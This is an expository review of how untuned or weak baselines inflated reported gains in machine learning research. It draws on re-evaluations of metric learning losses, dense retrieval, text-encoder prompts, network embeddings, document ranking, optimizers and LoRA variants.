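Most new methods for training image embeddings have been new loss functions. Papers from 2016 to 2019 compared these with two losses from 2006, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, and often reported more than double their accuracy. In 2019 and 2020, three teams trained old and new losses under the same conditions, and most of the reported improvement disappeared.

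### Contrastive and triplet losses

The contrastive loss uses pairs of images. Let d_p be the distance between the vectors of two images from the same class, and d_n the distance for two images from different classes:

loss = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The margins m_pos and m_neg are hyperparameters. With m_pos = 0 and m_neg = 1, a matching pair at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss, and a non-matching pair at 0.8 adds 0.2. A non-matching pair at 1.2 adds nothing, so training stops pushing the two items apart.

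The same two thresholds apply to every pair, although some classes vary far more than others. The triplet loss instead compares two distances from one image, the anchor a. One runs to a positive p from the same class and the other to a negative n from a different class:

loss = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

If the positive is at distance 0.6 from the anchor and the negative is at 0.9, the loss is 0 when the margin m is 0.1 and 0.7 when it is 1. Most triplets soon reach zero loss and stop contributing to training, so researchers usually add a mining rule that picks useful ones. Semi-hard mining, for example, picks negatives that are close to the anchor but farther from it than the positive is.

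Many later losses refine these two, and all of them compare images with each other. Classification losses instead train each image's embedding to match a vector learned for its class, and the class vectors are discarded after training. CosFace and ArcFace, both designed for face recognition, are classification losses.

### Faults in the published comparisons

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined how metric learning papers had obtained their gains. The field's standard datasets are CUB200 (11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird), Cars196 (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and Stanford Online Products, or SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products). The training and test classes don't overlap, so the network has to group images from classes it wasn't trained on.

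Papers used different starting networks, all pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. Before any further training, GoogLeNet has a Recall@1 of 41.1 per cent on CUB200, ResNet50 has 48.7 and BN-Inception has 51.1. A method trained on BN-Inception therefore has a 10-point head start over baselines copied from papers that used GoogLeNet. One widely cited 2017 paper claimed large gains for a method trained on ResNet50 over competitors that used GoogLeNet.

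Vector size differed too. In *Introspective Deep Metric Learning* (2023), one method's Recall@1 on CUB200 rises from 56.9 per cent with 32 numbers per vector to 66.4 with 128 and 70.7 with 512, then barely changes at 1,024. Other differences were visible only in the code. One 2019 paper never mentioned that its program froze part of the pretrained network, which added 2 points on CUB200 according to a comment in the code.

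Most of the papers also had no validation data. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training, reported the highest one, and used test scores to choose their hyperparameters too.

Papers had meanwhile reported very low scores for the old losses, and Musgrave and colleagues trace some of these scores to a 2016 paper. For a batch of N images, that paper's code used only N/2 pairs for the contrastive loss and N/3 triplets for the triplet loss. A batch of 32 images, with four from each of eight classes, contains 496 pairs and 2,688 triplets, so the code would have used only 16 pairs or about 10 triplets. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied these scores instead of training the baselines.

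### Thirteen losses in one search

Musgrave and colleagues trained 13 losses with the same network (BN-Inception), image processing, batch size (32) and embedding size (128). They tuned each loss with 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation, scoring every trial by four-fold cross-validation on the training classes, with each fold holding out whole classes. They then trained each loss's best configuration ten times. The table shows Recall@1 on the test classes for some of the losses, after concatenating the four cross-validation models' embeddings into one of 512 dimensions.

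| Loss | Year | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| NT-Xent (softmax with a temperature) | 2016 | 66.6 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Margin | 2017 | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| Normalised softmax (classification) | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace (classification) | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
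| ArcFace (classification) | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Multi-similarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |

The contrastive loss, one of the two oldest losses compared, performs best on CUB200. Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100 per cent over it, but on Cars196 the best loss in this comparison improves on it by less than 5 per cent.

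Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as relatively flat. That is fair compared with the gains earlier papers claimed, but it understates the advantage of some classification losses. CosFace beats the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on Cars196 and ArcFace beats it by 3.1 on SOP, while the 95 per cent confidence intervals are mostly within half a point. On SOP, all five classification losses in the study scored higher than every loss that compares images with each other. Earlier papers had left face recognition losses such as CosFace and ArcFace out of their comparisons, although nothing about them is specific to faces.

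Recall@1 also misses some differences because it counts only the nearest neighbour. Suppose the collection has ten other photographs of the same species as the bird in a query photograph. Recall@1 is the same whether only the first of the ten nearest neighbours is right or all ten are. Musgrave's team preferred MAP@R, which here adds up the precision at each correct rank and divides by ten. If only the first and tenth neighbours are right, MAP@R is (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12 per cent. By that measure, CosFace leads the contrastive loss on CUB200 by 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

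### Where the three re-evaluations differ

| | Fehérvári and colleagues | Roth and colleagues | Musgrave and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BN-Inception, some ResNet50 | ResNet50 | BN-Inception |
| Vector size | 64 | 128 | 128, or 512 when joined |
| Search | Grid | Small grid around published values | 50 Bayesian trials |
| Best losses | Normalised softmax | Margin and multi-similarity | Contrastive, CosFace or ArcFace, depending on the dataset |

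*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019) reran 12 methods. Their published Recall@1 scores on Cars196 ranged from 49.2 to 84.2 per cent, and their rerun scores ranged from 60.9 to 77.0 per cent. Two older losses gained 15 to 16 points, while several of the methods with the highest published scores lost 4 to 9 points, partly because their vectors were much shorter in the rerun.

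Normalised softmax scored highest on all three datasets, but its vectors were not quite equivalent to those of the other methods. It used 2,048 numbers reduced to one bit each, which take up as much memory as 64 numbers of 32 bits each. Fehérvári and colleagues also concluded that the triplet loss with semi-hard mining was the worst method and no longer worth using as a baseline. Their results don't fully support this, since another method scored 59.5 on Cars196, below the triplet loss's 60.9.

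The triplet loss did much better in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020), which trained it with four mining rules. On CUB200, its Recall@1 was 58.5 per cent with random triplets, 60.1 with semi-hard mining and 62.9 with distance-weighted sampling, which draws negatives from the whole range of distances. The margin loss, the best in the study, reached 63.1. On SOP, the mining rule alone changed the triplet loss's score by 9.5 points. A researcher who compares a new loss with the triplet loss can therefore make the gain much larger or smaller by choosing the mining rule.

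The margin loss ranked near the top in tests by Roth and colleagues and near the bottom in tests by Musgrave's team. Both the network and the mining rule probably contributed to this difference. Roth's team used ResNet50 and distance-weighted sampling, the mining rule that the loss's inventors designed for it, while Musgrave's team used BN-Inception and no mining rule. In Fehérvári's experiments, switching from BN-Inception to ResNet50 raised the margin loss's score on CUB200 from 51.3 to 59.6 per cent, while most other methods gained little or got worse.

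All three teams found much smaller differences between losses than the literature had reported. They disagree about which loss is best, and the disagreement is about as large as the differences they measured. Roth's team found that losses that compare images did slightly, but not significantly, better than classification losses, while the other two studies suggest the reverse.

### Did the fixed settings favour some losses?

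Musgrave's protocol tuned the settings inside each loss but kept the network's learning rate, the batch size and the vector size fixed. A loss that needs a large batch would have scored below its best.

The batch size is the most serious concern. In a batch of 32 with eight classes, a loss that compares images can contrast each product with only seven others. A classification loss contrasts it with the vectors of thousands of training classes at every step, much as some knowledge graph models train against every entity. Musgrave and colleagues repeated the CUB200 experiment with batches of 256 and got roughly the same results, except that FastAP improved markedly and performed about as well as the others. FastAP is designed to optimise the ranking of images within a batch, so it's unsurprising that it needs a larger batch. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (2024) gives the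 same reason for training its own ranking-based loss with large batches.

CUB200 has only 100 training classes, though, and the effect is larger on bigger datasets. *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025) is based on tens of thousands of training runs with DINOv2, a newer pretrained network. Classification losses worked well even with very small batches, but the losses that compare images overtook them at batch sizes of around 256 to 512. On SOP, classification losses had led in 2020 with batches of 32, but they fell behind at 256. The newer network may explain part of this reversal, but the objection was partly right.

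The fixed learning rate did less harm. Berton and colleagues found that 0.000001, the rate used in 2020, was a good choice for the network on average. The class vectors in a classification loss need a rate of about 1, a million times higher, and training them at the network's rate often lowered MAP@R by more than 10 per cent. Musgrave's team had tuned the class vectors' rate separately, so their classification losses avoided this drop.

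Fixing both the learning rate and the batch size may have put the contrastive loss at a disadvantage. On handwritten characters, Sors and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate at a fixed batch size reduced its performance by 3.4 per cent on average, because the balance between matching and non-matching pairs stayed wrong.

Vector size also changes how losses rank. Roth and colleagues found that the performance of different losses varied at the usual 128 dimensions for ResNet50 but seemed to converge at 512. In Musgrave's results on Cars196, ArcFace nearly matches CosFace when the four models' vectors are concatenated, but is 2.6 points behind with single 128-dimensional vectors.

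Some later papers made stricter comparisons. *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning* (2021) retuned its method without using the test data and reported those results in an appendix. *Deep Metric Learning with Chance Constraints* (2022) took its loss settings from Musgrave's search, retrained every competing method, and did not tune those settings further for its own method. The lack of further tuning puts the new method at a slight disadvantage, which makes any gain more convincing.

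The choice of dataset now limits what such comparisons can show. In the 2025 experiments, DINOv2 did about as well on CUB200 without further training as it did after training with any of the losses, so a ranking of losses on that dataset is mostly noise.

### A stronger keyword baseline for text search

Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), published by Karpukhin and colleagues in 2020, finds Wikipedia passages that answer a question. One text encoder turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers, another does the same for each passage, and the dot product of the two vectors is the passage's score. The baseline, BM25, scores a passage without embeddings, based on which of the question's words appear in it, and gives rare words more weight. Two hyperparameters control how much repeated words and passage length affect the score.

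In *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the published encoders in new software and reran BM25. The table gives the percentage of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages.

| Dataset | DPR, rerun | BM25, first reported | BM25, rerun | DPR's lead, first reported | DPR's lead, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.5 | 59.1 | 62.9 | 20.3 | 16.6 |
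| TriviaQA | 78.9 | 66.9 | 76.4 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| WebQuestions | 75.0 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| CuratedTREC | 88.8 | 70.9 | 80.7 | 18.2 | 8.1 |
| SQuAD | 52.0 | 68.8 | 71.1 | −17.2 | −19.1 |

DPR's scores hardly changed, but BM25's rose by nearly seven points on average. DPR still outscored this stronger baseline on four of the five datasets, though its lead on TriviaQA shrank by almost four fifths. The fifth dataset, SQuAD, had not been included in DPR's training data.

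The weak baseline had also hidden the benefit of combining BM25 with DPR. The DPR paper reported that adding BM25's score to DPR's didn't help in most cases. With the stronger BM25, the combination reached 82.7 per cent on Natural Questions, 3.2 points better than DPR alone. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because Ma and colleagues tuned the weight given to BM25 for each dataset, whereas the original paper had used one weight throughout. They couldn't find out why the first BM25 scores were so low, because the original team hadn't released its BM25 code.

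*Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) has since provided a reproducible BM25 for a widely used set of search tasks, but scores still depend on which implementation of BM25 is used. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a popular Python version scores 0.459 in NDCG@10 on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers, while the reference version scores 0.656. Qwen3-Embedding, a text encoder from 2025, scores 0.892. It beats both versions, but its lead over the Python version is almost twice its lead over the reference version.

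### The instruction as a hyperparameter

Many current text encoders take a short instruction, or prompt, along with the text, such as a request to find passages that answer the question. Changing the prompt changes the vector for the same text. The prompt is therefore a hyperparameter, but an unusual one, because researchers can change it at evaluation without retraining the model. Trying 40 prompts takes 40 evaluations instead of the 40 training runs needed to try 40 learning rates.

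Kostiuk and Evendoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much prompt wording affects the scores of six encoders on 11 English datasets. Three language models each wrote 15 prompts per dataset, and 38 to 45 remained after removing near-duplicates. For a typical combination of encoder and dataset, the standard deviation of the scores across prompts was 2 to 6 per cent of their mean. For some combinations with BGE encoders, it was 30 to 45 per cent.

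Even the typical standard deviation, 3 per cent of the average score, could produce a sizeable false gain. For an encoder that averages 70, it equals 2.1 points, and the best of 40 normally distributed scores would be about 4.5 points above the average.

The official scores come from a single prompt per dataset, and for most of the encoders they tended to lie above the median score of the tested prompts. Developers could produce this pattern without deliberately picking prompts to raise their scores, simply by keeping the wording that worked best during development. Some official scores were also too low, because the default prompt put the BGE encoders near the bottom of their range on a few tasks.

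Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then recalculated the ranking of the six encoders. When bge-large used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six, including bge-small, which is normally last, could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst. This second scenario doesn't occur on leaderboards, where developers control only their own prompts. But a researcher who runs all the baselines controls every prompt, so the result is an upper limit on how much a selective comparison could change the ranking.

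The simulation picked the best prompts by their benchmark scores, which amounts to tuning on the test data, so some of the advantage is luck. The encoders were also small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more or less sensitive.

### What a text leaderboard compares

The main public ranking of text encoders is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which started with 56 datasets for tasks such as search, clustering and classification. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes the trouble the benchmark's maintainers had reproducing developers' scores. Some encoders need a prefix before each query, some need a different prompt for each type of task, and some must skip the usual scaling of embeddings to length one. The BGE encoders scored far below their published results until the maintainers added support for prefixes.

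Training data is a larger problem. According to Chung and colleagues, the highest-ranked encoders got their scores by training on data from the benchmark's own tasks. The leaderboard now shows a zero-shot score,

z = 1 − n_train/n_total

where n_train is the number of benchmark datasets whose training data the encoder has used. An encoder trained on 2 out of 40 datasets would have a score of 95 per cent. At first, the leaderboard hid every encoder known to have a score below 100 per cent but kept those with undisclosed training data. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest, and the maintainers dropped the filter.

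The experiments on image losses are hard to repeat for these encoders because outsiders seldom have the training data. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes its three training stages and their learning rates, but contracts forbid disclosing part of its data. *Training LLMs to be Better Text Embedders through Bidirectional Reconstruction* (2025) notes that many developers don't say what they trained on, and it compares only encoders trained on public data. Even with the data, most teams don't have enough computing power to run a hyperparameter search for every baseline when the encoders have billions of parameters.

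A leaderboard rank therefore reflects a whole recipe of data, starting model, size, loss, prompts and tuning. That is enough for someone choosing an encoder, but it doesn't show which part of the recipe produced the gain. One exception is *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026), an open recipe for Southeast Asian languages that its developers tested on several starting models.

### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

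Researchers can still isolate one ingredient by training smaller encoders themselves. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) compared two ways of making matching pairs from unlabelled text under the same loss. One takes two different excerpts from a document, and the other encodes the same excerpt twice with different random parts of the network switched off, as SimCSE did. Using different excerpts worked better. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) changed only the training file, to measure how much an encoder gains from data made the same way as the benchmark's answers.

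Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?*, testing eight training strategies for encoders that handle both images and text. They used MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets, and began by tuning the baseline, an ordinary contrastive method called VLM2Vec. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0001 lifted its average Precision@1 (the same measure as Recall@1) from 59.8 to 63.2 per cent. Doubling the rank of the adapter, the small set of added weights being trained, brought it to 65.1. That is 1.5 points above the published score of UniME-V2, one of the newer strategies, and almost equal to that of another, LLaVE.

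They then trained every strategy with the same settings and data, and repeated six of the comparisons, including the five below, with two other starting models.

| Strategy | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 65.1 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| EGA (more weight on hard negatives) | 64.8 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| FN Risk (less weight on likely false negatives) | 65.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
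| HOBIT (harder batches) | 65.3 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| UniME-V2 (several changes) | 65.1 | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| B3 (several changes) | 69.0 | 70.2 | 73.3 |

Only B3 clearly beats the tuned baseline on all three starting models. It uses a separate pretrained model to rank the training examples, drops the highest-ranked negatives because they may be correct answers, and puts examples that are hard to tell apart into the same batch. Training took about 30 hours instead of 19, not counting the preparation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since UniME-V2 took nearly 40 hours and didn't improve on the baseline. When Li and colleagues removed B3's three components one at a time, the score fell to between 67.9 and 68.8, still well above the baseline.

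It is less certain that the other strategies fail. Li's team tuned the learning rate and adapter only for the baseline, using the benchmark's test scores. A strategy that changes the weights of the negatives also changes the size of the gradients, so it may need a different learning rate. The experiment shows that these strategies don't improve a well-tuned baseline when added without further tuning, but some might if they were tuned too.

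## Where does unequal tuning fail to explain the gains, and does the problem reach beyond embeddings?

In network embedding, default settings already do nearly as well as tuned ones. Network embedding gives a vector to every node of a network, such as a person in a social network. A common test is link prediction, in which researchers hide some of the links and check whether a model can tell them from pairs of unlinked nodes. *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction* (Mara, Lijffijt and de Bie, 2020) compared 17 embedding methods on seven networks, once with default settings and once after a grid search. Tuning made little difference in most cases, and raised the AUC significantly in only 8 per cent of the combinations of method and network, by up to 5 per cent. Scores barely changed for DeepWalk and node2vec, which treat random walks through the network as sentences and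 train skip-gram on them.

Some of the methods had little room to improve, since most of them reached an AUC of about 0.99 out of 1 on the Facebook network. But scores on the protein network were closer to 0.9, so limited room to improve isn't the whole explanation.

The comparison also understates the effect of tuning, because in both sets of runs Mara and colleagues tuned how node vectors are combined. Most of the methods produce a vector for each node, but the logistic regression judges pairs of nodes, so each pair's vectors have to be combined first. Researchers can average the two vectors, multiply them entry by entry, or use their differences. On validation data, the best and worst ways of combining them differed by 0.144 in AUC on average, far more than tuning the methods' own settings usually added.

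The algebra shows why averaging can be a poor choice. With weights w, the regression on the average of xᵢ and xⱼ computes

w·(xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 = (w·xᵢ)/2 + (w·xⱼ)/2

A linear classifier on the average of two nodes' embeddings adds one number per node, so it can express that both nodes are popular but not that they suit each other. Multiplying the embeddings entry by entry lets the classifier express how well the nodes suit each other, since weights of 1 then give the dot product. PRUNE, a neural method, did best with the average. On six of the seven networks, its AUC was within 0.005 of that of preferential attachment, a rule that only multiplies the two nodes' numbers of links.

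Careful tuning didn't put the embedding methods ahead of simple rules either. A logistic regression on five such rules, most based on the neighbours that two nodes share, had an average AUC of 0.963, tied with GraRep, the best embedding method by this measure. Papers that left these rules out would have overstated their progress even with perfectly tuned baselines.

### The classifier on top of the vectors

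Another common test is node classification, where a classifier predicts labels such as a blogger's interests from the node's vector. Gurukar, Vijayan and colleagues (2019), in *Network Representation Learning*, found that researchers rarely tune this classifier. One of their datasets was BlogCatalog, a network of 10,312 bloggers with 39 labels. On it, Laplacian eigenmaps, an old method that computes its vectors from a matrix of the network's links, had a Macro-F1 score of 3.9 per cent with the default logistic regression and 29.2 per cent with a tuned one. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

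Gurukar and colleagues give no reason for the jump, but the scale of the vectors probably explains it. The method requires that, in each dimension, the squares of the entries, each multiplied by its node's number of links, add up to 1. BlogCatalog has 333,983 links and each counts for two nodes, so the nodes' numbers of links add up to 667,966 and a typical entry is about 1/√667,966, or 0.001. A classifier needs weights in the hundreds to use such small entries, but logistic regression programs usually penalise large weights by default.

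A difference of 25 points is enough to reverse a comparison. The original DeepWalk paper reported a score of 27.3 per cent for its method on the same data, and the node2vec paper reported 21.1 per cent for DeepWalk. Laplacian eigenmaps scores below both figures with the default classifier and above both with the tuned one, though a tuned classifier might have raised DeepWalk's scores too.

Martin and Riebeling (2020), in *A Process for the Evaluation of Node Embedding Methods*, used random search to tune the embedding and the classifier together for four methods on four networks. Many different combinations did about equally well, so they concluded that a short search is usually enough, but also that default settings are "generally not a good choice". These findings are compatible because a method's many good configurations need not include the default. The type of classifier also mattered.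 On BlogCatalog, the embedding method LINE scored 0.339 in Micro-F1, which pools all the labels, with logistic regression, but only 0.054 with a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Always guessing the most frequent label scored 0.090.

### Real and illusory gains in document ranking

Document ranking has had a reputation for weak baselines since at least 2009. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that used Robust04, a set of news articles with 249 test queries. In 60 per cent of them, the best result was below that of RM3 with default settings. RM3 is an old addition to keyword search that adds words from the top documents to the query and searches again. The highest score in the 109 papers dated from 2009.

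They then tuned BM25 with RM3 and tested whether five neural models could improve on its ranking. Each document's final score was a weighted average of the neural model's score and the baseline's, with the weight chosen on validation data. The table shows average precision, which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document.

| Ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3, tuned | 0.3033 |
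| with DSSM | 0.3026 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2995 |
| with KNRM | 0.3036 |
| with DUET | 0.3051 |
| with DRMM | 0.3152 |

Only DRMM improved the ranking significantly, although its original comparison also used a weak baseline. The DRMM paper reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279 over plain BM25, and both scores are below those of untuned RM3. About half of that gain, 0.012 out of 0.024, reappeared over a much stronger baseline. A gain over a weak baseline may therefore be real, but someone has to repeat the experiment with a stronger baseline to find out.

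The four failures are weaker evidence about the other models than the success is about DRMM. Yang and colleagues used one software package's versions of all five models and trained them only on the relevance judgements that come with Robust04. They suggest that this may be too little data for models that have to learn which words have similar meanings. DRMM depends more on matching the query's own words.

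The next neural model, the text encoder BERT, did better. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (2019) added it to the same kind of tuned baseline and reported a highly significant improvement (p < 10⁻⁷). In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) described BERT's advantage as robust and widely replicated across tasks and domains. Lin had been one of the field's sharpest critics of weak baselines, which makes this judgement somewhat more credible.

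Other gains hold up when the settings change. SGNS kept most of its lead over PPMI on the MSR analogies, and DistMult cannot tell the two directions of a relation apart on WN18 under any setting. For language models, *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that the ranking of training datasets stayed the same across several learning rates and weight decays. Better data and better settings each raised the scores, and the two gains added up.

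### Language models and image generators, 2017

Outside embeddings, one of the clearest early cases concerns the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that was a standard language model before transformers. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared it with recurrent highway networks (RHN) and with NAS, a design found by automated search. They gave each model the same number of parameters and used Bayesian optimisation until the scores stopped improving. These are test perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small set of English text, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

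| Model | Published earlier | After the common search | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 4.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 3.2 |

Lower is better, so the LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that differences above 1.0 were robust to random variation between training runs, and the LSTM's lead over NAS is 1.4. A separate team reached 57.3 with an LSTM at about the same time. On Enwik8, where models predict characters instead of words, the larger LSTM and RHN tied, NAS lagged behind them, and an RHN published earlier remained slightly ahead of all three. The new models were trained for only about a tenth as long as that earlier RHN.

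Generative adversarial networks (GANs) went through a similar re-test. A GAN trains one network to generate images and another to tell them from real ones, and by 2017 researchers had proposed many loss functions for the pair. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven, using one architecture and a random search for each loss on each dataset. The comparison depends on embeddings in an unexpected place. The score, called the Fréchet Inception Distance, embeds real and generated images with a pretrained network and measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are. If the vectors had one dimension, it would be

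(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. A generator that produces good but nearly identical images gets a poor score because its σ is too small.

Lucic and colleagues found that, with enough trials and restarts, most of the GAN losses they compared reached similar scores, and none was consistently better than a loss from the original GAN paper. Repeating the study would take nearly seven years on a single GPU of the time. The study kept the architecture fixed, so it doesn't show how much improvements in architecture helped.

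### Optimizers, 2025 and 2026

Tuning is still a problem in work on large language models. Most developers train these models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay). Researchers have commonly claimed that newer optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any improvement, and repeated this until nothing helped.

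They measured speed in training data. For each model size, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss L after D tokens (pieces of text),

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

and used it to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match the new optimizer. If the new one reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as those reported for many of the new optimizers.

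Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because Lion, a newer optimizer, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Hidden settings also affected the results. The Sophia paper used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but its program didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With shuffled data, Sophia was not significantly faster on models below half a billion parameters.

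Small tuning errors matter so much here because the loss falls very slowly as computation grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is computation, a 2 per cent difference in loss is equivalent to a difference in computation of roughly 0.02/0.05, or 40 per cent.

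Qiu and colleagues also dispute the finding that the gains shrink as models grow. They tested Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, which multiply gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately. They tuned all three on a model with 190 million parameters, then calculated how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. With these rules, all three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they kept the same settings for larger models. When Muon used a scaling rule that suits AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

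Poor tuning can therefore hide a real gain as well as create a false one. It is less clear that it hid one in the earlier study, because Wen and colleagues had fitted a formula for how each optimizer's best settings change with scale. They checked the formula against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. If it was less accurate for Muon, the study would have understated Muon's advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again measured a gain of about 10 per cent for Muon with ordinary weight decay at that size. A modified version that fixes the size of the weight matrices kept a gain of 20 to 30 per cent, which grew with longer training. So some newer optimizers are probably faster than AdamW, but by much less than a factor of two.

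### LoRA variants and learning rates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapts a language model to a new task by training far fewer numbers than the model contains. It leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces Wx + BAx. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with a rank of 16 contain 131,072 together. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked 64 papers that proposed improvements to LoRA and found that 46 had used a fixed learning rate. Only one had tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

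They then tuned LoRA and nine variants themselves. Once each method had its own learning rate, the best scores were within 1 to 2 percentage points on most models and tasks, and no variant consistently beat plain LoRA. The table compares LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts A and B from the largest singular values of W. It shows the percentage of maths problems that Gemma-3-1B solved after training with batches of 64.

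| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| 0.002 | 13.3 | 9.6 |

PiSSA appears to be 4.6 points better at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 1.4 points worse at 0.00063. When each method uses its best rate, the difference is 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½λθ², where λ is the curvature and θ is the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/λ. Ten times the curvature therefore requires a learning rate about ten times lower. On another model, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature and did best at a tenth of LoRA's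 learning rate. The relation is approximate, since two other variants had up to 100 times the curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

A few improvements to LoRA may be real. The LoRA-One paper reported a gain of about 2 per cent after a thorough search over learning rates, and Lee and colleagues didn't test that variant. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), changing the learning rate moved LoRA's average on GLUE from 55.2 to 79.7. Only one variant, RaSA, clearly beat 79.7 at its best learning rate, scoring 81.4.

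Settings can also affect scientific conclusions that aren't about which method is best. Linguists train language models to study which features of grammar a type of model can learn. Ning, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replicated three such studies in *On the Effect of Hyperparameters in Language Modeling for Computational Linguistics*, varying the settings within a practical range. Modest changes altered some of the conclusions about what the models had learned and could reverse their ranking. One type of model may therefore seem better suited to language just because it was trained better.

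### When tuning matters most

An old baseline often gains more from tuning than a new method, but age is only a rough guide. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the much newer RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it extensively while developing it. ComplEx was only two years older than ConvE, yet it gained seven times as much on FB15K-237. DeepWalk was among the older methods in its benchmark but gained almost nothing. Whether anyone has recently tuned the baseline for the task matters more than its age, which is why AdamW could be badly tuned while nearly everyone was using it.

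The number of settings poorly predicts how much tuning will help. DeepWalk and node2vec have several settings but hardly improved with tuning. CNE, a network embedding method with only its learning rate to tune, was among those that improved most. The learning rate alone also accounts for the large effects in AdamW and LoRA. Having more settings mainly makes good values harder to find. Even with Bayesian optimisation, Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one LSTM.

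Very large claimed gains have often shrunk the most when re-tested. Papers on LoRA variants reported improvements of 10 to 40 per cent, and several papers on optimizers reported a doubling of speed. The SOAP paper, one of the few that tuned AdamW separately, claimed a smaller speedup of 1.4 times, which came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But BERT's large gains in document ranking were real, and a small gain can easily come from tuning alone. Researchers also tend to re-test results that look suspicious, so these studies probably exaggerate how often large gains disappear.

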